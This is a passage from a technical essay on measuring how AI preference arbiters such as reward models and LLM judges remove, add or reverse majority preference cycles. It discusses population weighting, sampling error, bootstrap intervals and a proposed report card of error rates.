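The size of the cyclic component would not be a safe substitute for that count, because in theory the component is purely cyclic only if the arrows average out to zero. In the trained Gemma version, where every arrow has length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the component may therefore contain some of the ranking. An evaluator can get HRC's true cyclic part by using HodgeRank to split its complete predictions for every pair. To find HRC's cycles, the evaluator still has to check which response wins each pair.

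## What counts as the population's true majorities

The example with 21 people lists everyone's ranking, so its majorities are certain. With real people, an evaluator has to decide who belongs to the population and then estimate its majorities from a sample. Either step can create or remove a cycle before the arbiter has answered anything.

### The same votes with different weights

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first problem with an invented example. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users compare three language models, and within each group every pairwise comparison splits 80% to 20%.

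| Contest | English speakers prefer | Spanish speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 or Model 2 | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| Model 2 or Model 3 | Model 2 | Model 2 |
| Model 1 or Model 3 | Model 1 | Model 3 |

Model 1 is the English speakers' Condorcet winner, while the Spanish speakers' majorities form a cycle. The groups disagree about only one pair, so the larger group decides whether the combined population has a cycle. The maximal lottery, which becomes a mixture when there is no Condorcet winner, changes abruptly at the halfway point:

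| Share of English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the last two rows, the share of all users who prefer Model 3 to Model 1 falls only from 50.6% to 49.4%.

(The Spanish majorities are actually too large for people who each have a ranking, because the majorities in a cyclic triad can't average more than two thirds. With majorities of two thirds, the cycle would still exist, but English speakers could break it with about 36% of the population.)

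The real data in the study come from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, because the dataset contained no other information about the users. There were 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese.

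Across all votes, the maximal lottery consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which means no other model beat it. But the English-language votes favored o4 Mini over Gemini 2.5 Pro, while votes in the other three languages favored Gemini. An evaluator who counted only English-language votes would therefore find either a different Condorcet winner or none.

Other pairs were just as divided. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculated how often two randomly drawn votes would come from languages with opposite majorities. The five most divided pairs scored between 42% and 47%, out of a maximum of 50%. But some of these majorities rest on very few votes. The Chinese-language preference for Gemini 2.0 Flash over Opus 4 comes from five comparisons. Also, if users of every language were evenly split on all 253 pairs, the majorities in the three smaller languages would still all differ from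 the English majority on about 32 pairs by chance.

The study proposes a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst-case win rate over a range of possible group sizes. When any mix of the four languages is possible, the lottery spreads its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Unlike an ordinary maximal lottery, a robust lottery can mix options even when there is no cycle. For example, if one group prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to X by the same margin, the robust lottery splits evenly between them, even though two options can't form a cycle.

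Some majorities don't depend on how the groups are weighted. If a majority of every group prefers X to Y, so does a majority of any combination of the groups, and a cycle that every group shares in the same direction will remain under any reweighting. The cycle among the 21 people does depend on the weights, because it would disappear if any one of their three blocs grew to more than half the population.

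Before looking for cycles, an evaluator should define the population and decide whether to count people or votes. LMArena's votes are anonymous, so someone who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once.

### Sampling error

Suppose a large population has the same preferences in the same proportions as the 21 people, so that 57% prefer C to A. In about 7% of random samples of 101 people, a majority will prefer A to C, and the true cycle will disappear.

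Sampling can also produce a false cycle. In the earlier variation, two people swap A and C, so A beats C by 11 to 10 and there is no cycle. A sample from a population with those proportions will often show one anyway:

| People in the sample | True cycle disappears (12 to 9 for C over A) | False cycle appears (11 to 10 for A over C) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 29% | 38% |
| 101 | 7% | 32% |
| 301 | 0.6% | 20% |
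| 1,001 | Almost never | 7% |

These errors affect the arbiter's score. If the sample misses the true cycle, an arbiter that matches the real majorities appears to have added a cycle, and Arbiter 1, which removed the true cycle, appears to have made no cycle error.

It also matters whether the same people judge every pair. The nine people who prefer A to C are the same nine who prefer D to C. If everyone in the sample gives a full ranking, the two majorities can only reverse together, and the sample's majorities then form the ranking A B D C E. If the evaluator recruits 101 different people for each pair, the two majorities can reverse independently. The chance that only C over D reverses is then about 7%, and that would give the "true" tournament the same false cycle as Arbiter 2's output.

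Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, measured such errors with data from eight national election surveys in the United States, Germany and France, each covering three candidates or parties. They treated each survey as a complete population, drew 10,000 random samples of each size, and compared each sample's majorities with the survey's. The table gives some of their results.

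| Survey | People in the sample | Intransitive majorities | Correct winner | Correct full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 3% | 63% | 29% |
| United States, 1996 | 50 | 0% | 96% | 80% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 500 | About 0% | 66% | 65% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | About 0% | 81% | 81% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 9 | About 0% | 100% | 95% |

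The sample size needed to identify a population's majority preferences reliably depends on how close the votes are. A sample of nine French Communists was a better guide to their group's majority preferences than a sample of 2,000 West Germans was to theirs, because 92% of the Communists preferred François Mitterrand to both of his opponents.

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that wrong majorities are a much bigger problem than cycles. That holds for the surveys they studied, but getting a majority wrong can also mean getting a cycle wrong. When the population has a cycle, as the 21 people do, reversing one close majority is enough to hide it.

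### Bootstrap probabilities and close votes

An evaluator with only one sample can estimate its reliability by bootstrapping. This means drawing a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the people surveyed, recalculating the majorities, and repeating this thousands of times. An arrow's bootstrap probability is the share of these new samples in which it keeps its original direction. A cyclic triad's bootstrap probability is the share in which all three of its arrows keep theirs.

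If the 21 people were a sample from a larger population, a majority would prefer C to A in 75% of bootstrap resamples, A to B in 98%, and B to C in 98%. The whole cycle would appear in 71% of them. The evaluator has to resample each person together with all their answers, because resampling each pair of options separately would lose the correlation between a person's answers.

If only the probability of each arrow is known, the probability of the whole cycle can still be bounded. It is at most the probability of the least certain arrow, which is 75% here, and at least 1 minus the sum of the three arrows' chances of reversal, which is 71%. *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations* derives upper and lower bounds on the probability that a sample gives the right majorities, using either pairwise or ranking probabilities.

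Bootstrapping measures only random error. If a survey recruited too many people from one bloc, every new sample would tend to repeat the imbalance.

It is safer to put uncertain triads in their own category and report how many there are than to ignore close majorities, because ignoring them discards cycles first. Every cyclic triad contains at least one majority of two thirds or less, while a transitive triad can be unanimous throughout. If the evaluator uses only majorities with a bootstrap probability of at least 95%, for example, C over A and C over D both drop out. Those are the only majorities that Arbiters 1 and 2 got wrong, so both arbiters would look perfect.

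Evaluators also need a clear rule for ties. In the 1996 American survey, 50% of respondents preferred Bob Dole to Ross Perot, 36% preferred Perot, and 14% rated them equally. Regenwetter and colleagues count this as a majority for Dole because more people preferred him than Perot. Under a rule that required more than half of all respondents, there might be no majority. Evaluators should avoid breaking ties with a coin flip, because three tied pairs would then form a cycle one time in four.

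### How often majorities cycle

Elections provide little evidence of cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found virtually none among major candidates or parties, though few studies had tested for them. The rare cycles tended to involve low-ranked alternatives that voters couldn't easily tell apart. Such cycles would hardly affect the choice of a winner, unlike the 2021 cycle in Minneapolis.

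Theoretical estimates are higher because they usually assume that every ranking of the options is equally likely. With three options, this assumption gives a very large sample an 8.8% chance of containing a majority cycle. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that no other population gives a higher chance unless its own majorities are intransitive. If the population's majorities are transitive and even one pair has a clear majority, the chance of a cycle tends to zero as the sample grows.

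The proof applies only to very large samples. Tsetlin and colleagues show how to construct, for any fixed sample size, a population that has no cycle but whose samples have one almost half the time. In their construction, barely more than half the population holds one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, and the rest are split between the other two.

Cycles seem much more common in *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), but its voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed or length of output, rather than people. Each metric ranks language models on their results in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 ranks above Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 ranks above GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 on two.

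The researchers searched many combinations and counted a subject as cyclic if any of them produced a cycle. By that count, 51 of the 57 subjects were cyclic. But across 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, the majorities were transitive 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

As with the English and Spanish speakers, whether there was a cycle depended on which voters were included, in this case which metrics. With three accuracy metrics, the majorities were always transitive. Replacing one of them with a measure of efficiency lowered the rate of transitivity only to 99.94%, but replacing two lowered it to 80.84%.

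Gordienko and colleagues also bootstrapped the exam questions, treating accuracy, speed and length as the voters. Where the original majorities were transitive, the same model beat all the others in 87.1% of resamples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. An evaluator can therefore be fairly sure which model wins without knowing how the rest rank.

Human feedback on AI responses would be more relevant than elections or metrics, but few datasets have enough votes on the same responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) introduces one of the better candidates, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Ten people is still a small sample. If the true split on a pair is 12 to 9, ten people will give the correct majority about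 56% of the time, a tie 22% and the wrong majority 22%.

The same researchers ran a separate survey with many more votes per question. Each of 15,000 people saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose a favorite from four responses, giving about 5,000 choices per prompt. Random error would be small, but a favorite doesn't show how somebody ranks the other three responses, so favorites alone can't reveal a cycle, however many people answer. Among the 21 people, nine have A as their favorite, six have B and six have C. Counting only favorites, A leads C by 9 to 6, even though C beats A by 12 to 9, because the six people whose favorite is B also prefer C to A.

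Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002), in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations*, point out that almost no election or survey records a complete ranking or every pairwise comparison for each voter. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the majorities, and the result can depend on the model they use.

The choice of responses also matters, since people can't reveal a disagreement if all the responses are alike. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model generated four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses the second approach, so it is better suited to finding cycles than a dataset of near-identical answers.

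Synthetic populations avoid these difficulties. The evaluator writes the rankings, so the majorities are exact and can contain as many cycles as the test requires. But the frequency of cycles reflects the evaluator's choices, and if a language model generates the preferences, the people are simulated too. Synthetic populations are best for testing whether an arbiter can preserve a cycle, while surveys are needed to find out how often that ability matters. The evaluator can also draw samples of realistic size from a synthetic population to see how many of its cycles a survey would miss.

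### Is majority preference the right standard?

Even an exact majority may be the wrong thing for an arbiter to match. One reason is that a majority shows how many people prefer an option, but not how much they care. Suppose each of the 12 people who prefer C to A would gain one point of well-being from C, and each of the other nine would lose five. C wins the vote, but choosing it lowers the group's total well-being by 33 points. Accounting for how much people care is difficult because somebody has to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and people have an incentive to exaggerate.

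Another objection is that majorities can override minorities completely. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two options that split the population almost evenly. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, both standard reward-model training and Nash learning from human feedback always choose the option with slightly more support. A proportional policy would give each option a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Among the 21 people, that would be 9/21 for A and 6/21 each for B and C. A policy generally can't both be proportional and choose the Condorcet winner, so Kim and colleagues offer a method with an adjustable trade-off between the two.

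A group that wants one statement everyone can accept needs a different standard. The Habermas Machine selects its statements by the Schulze rule, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this rule is too majoritarian for finding common ground. They prefer the proportional veto core, which lets a minority block an option that it ranks low enough. For a finite list, a coalition can block an option if there is a set of alternatives that every member prefers to that option, and the set's share of the list plus the coalition's share of the people exceeds 100%.

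This standard would exclude C in the example because the nine people in the largest bloc, 43% of the population, all prefer A, B and D to C. Those three are 60% of the alternatives, and the two percentages add up to more than 100%. Only A and B remain, although C belongs to the top cycle and beats A. An arbiter that chose A over C could therefore find common ground well while misrepresenting the majority.

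Pairwise votes may not contain enough information to protect minorities. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six language models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A second population has ten equal groups with varied rankings but the same percentages on every pair.

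Both populations have the majority ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. In the first, the top three are the three least favorite models of 40% of people. In the second, the top three include everyone's favorite. Distances, triad counts and curl can't distinguish these populations because they use only the pairwise results. Haghtalab and colleagues instead test whether more than 1/*k* of users prefer some excluded model to all of the top *k*. The top three fail this test in the first population because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c.

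These are good objections to letting majorities decide everything, but weaker objections to measuring how an arbiter departs from majority preferences. Reporting that Arbiter 1 put A above C against the wishes of 12 out of 21 people doesn't imply that it should have chosen C. If its designers wanted to protect a minority or give weight to strong preferences, readers can see in the report which majorities the arbiter overruled to do so. If the designers claimed that the arbiter shows what most people want, the report shows that the claim is false.

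This defense fails once the score is used for more than describing arbiters. Developers who train an arbiter to minimize its disagreement with the majority have adopted majority rule in practice, even if they deny it in the documentation. So has anyone who ranks arbiters on a leaderboard by that score alone.

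## Reporting removed and added cycles side by side

An arbiter can remove a cycle only where the population has one, and can add one only where it doesn't. A report should therefore count each error against its own opportunities:

- removal rate = removed cycles / the population's cyclic triads
- addition rate = added cycles / the population's transitive triads

The majority preferences of the 21 people contain one cyclic triad and nine transitive ones. For cycles removed and cycles added, Arbiter 1 scores 1/1 and 0/9, Arbiter 2 scores 0/1 and 1/9, and Arbiter 3 scores 1/1 and 1/9. Arbiter 4 scores 0/1 and 0/9, which looks perfect, but it reverses the one cycle. Reversed cycles therefore need their own line, where Arbiter 4 scores 1/1.

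Doctors judge a screening test in much the same way, by how many sick people it misses and how many healthy people it flags.

### What existing tests leave out

No published AI benchmark appears to report both rates for the same arbiter, so the format proposed here combines established parts in a new way. One obstacle, Wang and colleagues note, is that nobody has assembled a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. They regard transitivity as generally a good sign in a judge, especially without such a dataset.

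Some tests use only cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the paper on the General Preference Model (GPM), built four such datasets from UltraFeedback. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Bradley-Terry models give each response a single score, so they can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right. GPM kept every cycle, but the data had no transitive triads, so the test couldn't show whether GPM also adds false cycles.

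The "dominant plus cycle" data that Huang and colleagues used come closer, since each prompt has one cyclic triad and three transitive ones. But they scored only the share of pairs that a model got right. A model with one wrong pair out of six scores 83% whether it reversed a preference within the cycle, which removes the cycle, or put a member of the cycle above the dominant response, which keeps the cycle and adds another. Checking each triad would give both the removal rate and the addition rate from the same data.

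The nearest two-sided precedent comes from statistics. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, planted cyclic patterns in simulated comparisons and tested methods for finding them. They reported how often a method's selection included all the true triads, and how many triads it selected relative to the true number. With 20 items, 30 comparisons per pair and two planted triads, a standard technique called the LASSO selected 4.2 times too many triads on average, while their own method selected the right number. When comparisons were scarce, however, their method was more likely to miss the planted triads. Either figure alone would have favored a different method. (They look for circulation, as HodgeRank does, so a triad they find may still be transitive.)

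They also analyzed the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, in which 20 football teams each played every other team twice. The LASSO found no cyclic triads, and their method found three. Nobody knows the true pattern, so these data can't show whether the LASSO missed three real cycles or their method reported three false ones. Measuring both error rates requires a population whose majorities the evaluator knows.

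### Random errors remove cycles at three times the rate

Suppose an arbiter gets each pair wrong independently with the same probability *e*. Nikolow and colleagues generate some of their random tournaments by applying errors like these to a ranking, and call this the Condorcet noise model.

A cyclic triad becomes transitive if the arbiter reverses any one of its arrows or any two:

removal rate = 3*e*(1 − *e*)² + 3*e*²(1 − *e*) = 3*e*(1 − *e*)

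A transitive triad with the order X, Y, Z becomes cyclic if the arbiter reverses only X over Z, or only the other two arrows:

addition rate = *e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)

So an arbiter with no tendency toward either error will remove cycles at three times the rate it adds them. The chance of reversing a cycle is *e*³.

An arbiter that is wrong about one pair in ten has a removal rate of 27% and an addition rate of 9%. A reader who saw those figures without the baseline might wrongly conclude that the arbiter favors acyclic preferences.

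The expected counts give the opposite impression. For the 21 people, the arbiter removes 0.27 cycles on average and adds 0.81. Errors of this kind add more cycles than they remove whenever fewer than a quarter of the population's triads are cyclic, as in almost any realistic population. A report should print the fractions so readers can see both the rates and the counts.

### When errors fall on close votes

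The three-to-one ratio depends on the arbiter being equally likely to get any pair in a triad wrong. Real arbiters may make more mistakes where people are closely divided. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4-Turbo, which was least transitive when judging models of similar quality.

Suppose an arbiter is wrong 30% of the time on the two pairs with a margin of 3 (C over A and C over D), 10% of the time on the two with a margin of 9, and never on the unanimous ones. It keeps the cycle among A, B and C with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, so it removes the cycle 43% of the time. Only two transitive triads can become cyclic. The triad of A, C and D becomes cyclic 21% of the time, when the arbiter gets C over D wrong and C over A right. The triad of B, C and D becomes cyclic 3% of the time, when the arbiter gets B over C and C over D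 wrong.

| Errors | Wrong pairs, on average | Removal rate | Addition rate | Cycles removed and added, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every pair | 0.8 | 22% | 7.4% | 0.22 and 0.66 |
| More likely on close votes | 0.8 | 43% | 2.7% | 0.43 and 0.24 |

Both arbiters get the same number of pairs wrong, but the ratio of the two rates is 3 for the first and about 16 for the second, and the second also removes more cycles than it adds. This happens because a cycle needs at least one fairly close vote, while many transitive triads have none. A high removal rate can therefore come from ordinary errors on close votes.

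Instead of relying on the formula, an evaluator should simulate a baseline:

1. Estimate how often the arbiter is wrong at each size of margin, using only pairs that belong to no cyclic triad.
2. Apply those error rates to every pair in every population, and generate thousands of artificial outputs.
3. Compare the arbiter's actual rates with the range in the simulation.

The first step leaves out pairs in cycles so that errors specific to cycles don't affect the baseline used to detect them. For example, C over A and C over D have the same margin, but only C over A is in the cycle. An arbiter that got C over A wrong far more often than C over D would have a problem with cycles in particular, perhaps because it could see its earlier answers and tried to stay consistent with them.

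A ready-made error model such as Bradley-Terry can be a misleading baseline for long lists. Pokharel and colleagues prove that when Bradley-Terry scores are evenly spaced, random errors produce cyclic triads almost entirely among close neighbors. The number of cyclic triads then grows only in proportion to the number of items, so their share of all triads shrinks toward zero. But when the researchers tested language models on homeless services and emergency triage, that share stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. Against this baseline, almost any language model would seem to add far too many cycles to a list of several hundred items.

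Even if an arbiter removes exactly as many cycles as the baseline predicts from its difficulty with close votes, it has still given readers a ranking that the majorities don't support.

### Choosing and pooling populations

A single population is rarely enough. The removal rate is 0/0 if the population's majorities form a ranking, and the addition rate is 0/0 if there are only three alternatives and the majorities form a cycle. A benchmark therefore needs populations of both kinds.

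Nearly identical populations are the hardest test. In the earlier variation on the 21-person population, two people swap A and C, which turns the majorities into the ranking A B C D E. The original and the variation together have one cyclic triad and 19 transitive ones. An arbiter that answers correctly for the original and repeats those answers for the variation removes 0/1 cycles and adds 1/19. One that gives Arbiter 1's answers both times removes 1/1 and adds 0/19. Only an arbiter that responds to the two people's swap can score zero on both measures. The benchmark should also include stronger cycles, since few users will care whether an arbiter can tell a 12 to 9 split from a 10 to 11 split. Three blocs of seven people give the strongest cycle possible with 21 people, in which each majority is 14 to 7.

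Drawing populations at random yields few cycles. Even if every ranking of three alternatives is equally likely, only about 8.8% of very large populations have a cycle, so an evaluator would need to draw more than 1,100 populations to get 100 with a cycle. Constructing the rankings by hand or with a program is quicker. The evaluator should then report the cyclic populations separately, as *Close and Sort* does in part of its results. Among the cases with a cyclic triad in that paper's LLM-judge data, its method had 44% lower normalized regret than the Borda count.

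An evaluator can calculate a removal rate across populations by dividing the total cyclic triads removed by the total present, or by averaging the populations' separate rates, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose 20 populations have one cyclic triad each and another has 20, and an arbiter removes only those last 20. Dividing the totals gives 20/40, or 50%, while averaging the rates gives 1/21, or about 5%. Dividing the totals is the better default, because a rate based on one triad can only be 0% or 100%. But the evaluator should keep the lists about equally long and also report the number of cyclic populations in which the arbiter removed at least one cycle.

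### Intervals when cycles are few

If there is only one cyclic triad and the arbiter removes it, the removal rate is 1/1, but this estimate is nearly useless because the usual exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. If the arbiter removed 30 of 100 cycles, the interval would run from 21% to 40%, assuming the 100 results were independent.

Cycles within one population are not independent, because they share pairs. In a population whose majorities matched Arbiter 2's output, both cycles would contain C over A, and one wrong answer about that pair would remove both. Singh and Davidov show that the overlap is unavoidable. With four or more alternatives, a circulation around one triad is always a combination of circulations around three others.

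The evaluator should therefore bootstrap whole populations, drawing each with all its triads, and recalculate both rates each time. This gives far wider intervals than treating every triad as a separate observation, and they reflect the uncertainty better. The bootstrap fails when an arbiter has removed no cycles, since every resample will also have no removals. As a rough rule, if an arbiter removes no cycles in *k* independently drawn cyclic populations, the true share of such populations in which it would remove one is probably below 3/*k*. With thirty populations, that limit is about 10%.

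When the populations come from surveys, the bootstrap should resample the respondents too, so that the interval also reflects uncertainty about the true majorities.

### Weighting triads by their margins

Plain rates treat a cycle that depends on one person's vote the same as a cycle in which every majority is two to one. An evaluator can instead weight each cyclic triad by its weakest margin, which is also how the voting method Split Cycle measures a cycle's strength. If there are two cycles, with weakest margins of 1 and 7, an arbiter that removes only the first has a plain removal rate of 1/2 but a weighted rate of 1/8.

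The weakest margin works less well for transitive triads. Arbiter 2 adds a cycle on A, C and D by overruling a 12 to 9 majority, while Arbiter 3 adds one on B, C and D by overruling a unanimous preference. Both triads have a weakest margin of 3, from C over D, so the two errors would count the same.

A better weight is the smallest total margin that an arbiter would have to overrule to make the error. For a cyclic triad, this is still the weakest margin. For a transitive triad with the order X, Y, Z, it is the smaller of the margin of X over Z and the sum of the other two margins. The triad A, C, D has a weight of 3, B, C, D has a weight of 12, and the other seven transitive triads have a weight of 21 each, so the total for all nine is 162. Arbiter 2's weighted addition rate is 3/162, or about 2%, and Arbiter 3's is 12/162, or about 7%.

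This weighting is new and untested, so the plain rates should come first. The weighting also makes an arbiter that fails only on close votes look better. That is reasonable if those votes came from a small sample, but less reasonable if the evaluator counted the whole population.

### Refusals, ties and rankings

With five alternatives, each pair belongs to three triads, so one refusal leaves three triads incomplete. Pokharel and colleagues could safely ignore incomplete triads because they chose the missing pairs at random. But an arbiter that refuses determines which pairs are missing, and it may well refuse on the most divisive ones.

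An arbiter might decline to choose between A and C but match the majority on the other nine pairs. If the evaluator drops incomplete triads, the population's only cycle is left out of the count and the removal rate becomes 0/0. It is better to calculate the rates twice, once with each possible answer. With C over A, the arbiter matches the majority on every pair and keeps the cycle. With A over C, it removes the cycle. Its removal rate therefore lies between 0/1 and 1/1, while its addition rate is 0/9 either way. Many refusals will produce a wide range, which is appropriate because the missing answers leave the rate uncertain.

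When the population ties on a pair, the triads that contain it have no correct classification, so the evaluator should leave them out and report how many there were. When the arbiter reports a tie, the evaluator can treat it as a refusal but should list it separately, because "people are evenly split" is a factual claim that would be wrong if the vote was 15 to 6.

An arbiter needs a mark next to its name if it could only return rankings or if it filters out cycles before answering. Either constraint guarantees a removal rate of 100% and an addition rate of 0%, so the excess over the Kemeny minimum is more informative for these arbiters.

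### The case for and against one score

Two rates are often not enough to determine which arbiter is better. Arbiter 1 scores 100% and 0%, and Arbiter 2 scores 0% and 11%, so each is better on one rate. Anyone who has to choose a system, or tune one automatically, must weigh one rate against the other. An official formula for combining them at least makes that trade-off public, whereas readers given only the two rates will each make up their own formula.

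Averaging the removal and addition rates is a poor way to combine them because it gives an excellent reward model the same score as random noise. Any arbiter that can only return rankings, such as a reward model, removes every cycle and adds none, so it scores 50%. An arbiter that tosses a coin for each pair also scores 50%, since it removes 75% of cycles and adds cycles to 25% of transitive triads.

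Counting all cycle errors together has a different flaw. For the 21 people, a ranking always makes exactly one such error in ten triads, while an arbiter that answers pairs separately and gets 90% of them right makes 1.08 on average. The ranking scores slightly better, even though it can't represent a cycle. The total also depends on how many cycles the benchmark's designers included. Half the populations in a benchmark might have cycles, compared with one in twenty where the arbiter is used. The evaluator can use the separate rates of removed and added cycles to adjust for the new mix, at least roughly, but can't recover those rates from a total.

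A single score makes sense when somebody can state how much harm each error does in a particular use. If an organization sends every deadlock to a committee, an added cycle wastes a meeting, while a removed cycle may lead it to adopt a plan even though most of its members prefer another one on the list. That organization can sensibly choose an arbiter by multiplying the expected number of each error by its harm and adding the results. An organization that weighs the errors differently could reasonably choose the other arbiter, so the report should still include both rates.

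### A report card for the four arbiters

The card below assumes that all four arbiters answered separate questions about each pair, with no refusals or ties. The rows for expected cycles give the average result if the same number of wrong answers fell on randomly chosen pairs.

| | Arbiter 1 | Arbiter 2 | Arbiter 3 | Arbiter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to return cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
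| **Removed cycles** | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| **Added cycles** | 0/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0/9 |
| **Reversed cycles** | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Triads with cycle errors | A, B, C | A, C, D | A, B, C; B, C, D | A, B, C |
| Expected removed cycles | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Expected added cycles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Incomplete triads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs wrong (of 10) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
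| Margin-weighted disagreement (of 150) | 3 | 3 | 24 | 21 |
| Condorcet winner | Invented | Correctly absent | Invented | Correctly absent |
| Top-cycle overlap | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The three rows in bold are enough to tell the four arbiters apart. The lower rows show how much else each one got wrong.

Random mistakes could plausibly explain each of the results for Arbiters 1, 2 and 3. How surprising Arbiter 4's reversed cycle is depends on where it makes mistakes. If mistakes are equally likely on all ten pairs, three random mistakes would fall on exactly the cycle's three pairs 1 time in 120. If Arbiter 4 makes mistakes only on the four pairs where the population is divided, the chance rises to 1 in 4. An evaluator would need results from many more populations to tell whether Arbiter 4 tends to reverse cycles or got these three pairs wrong by chance.
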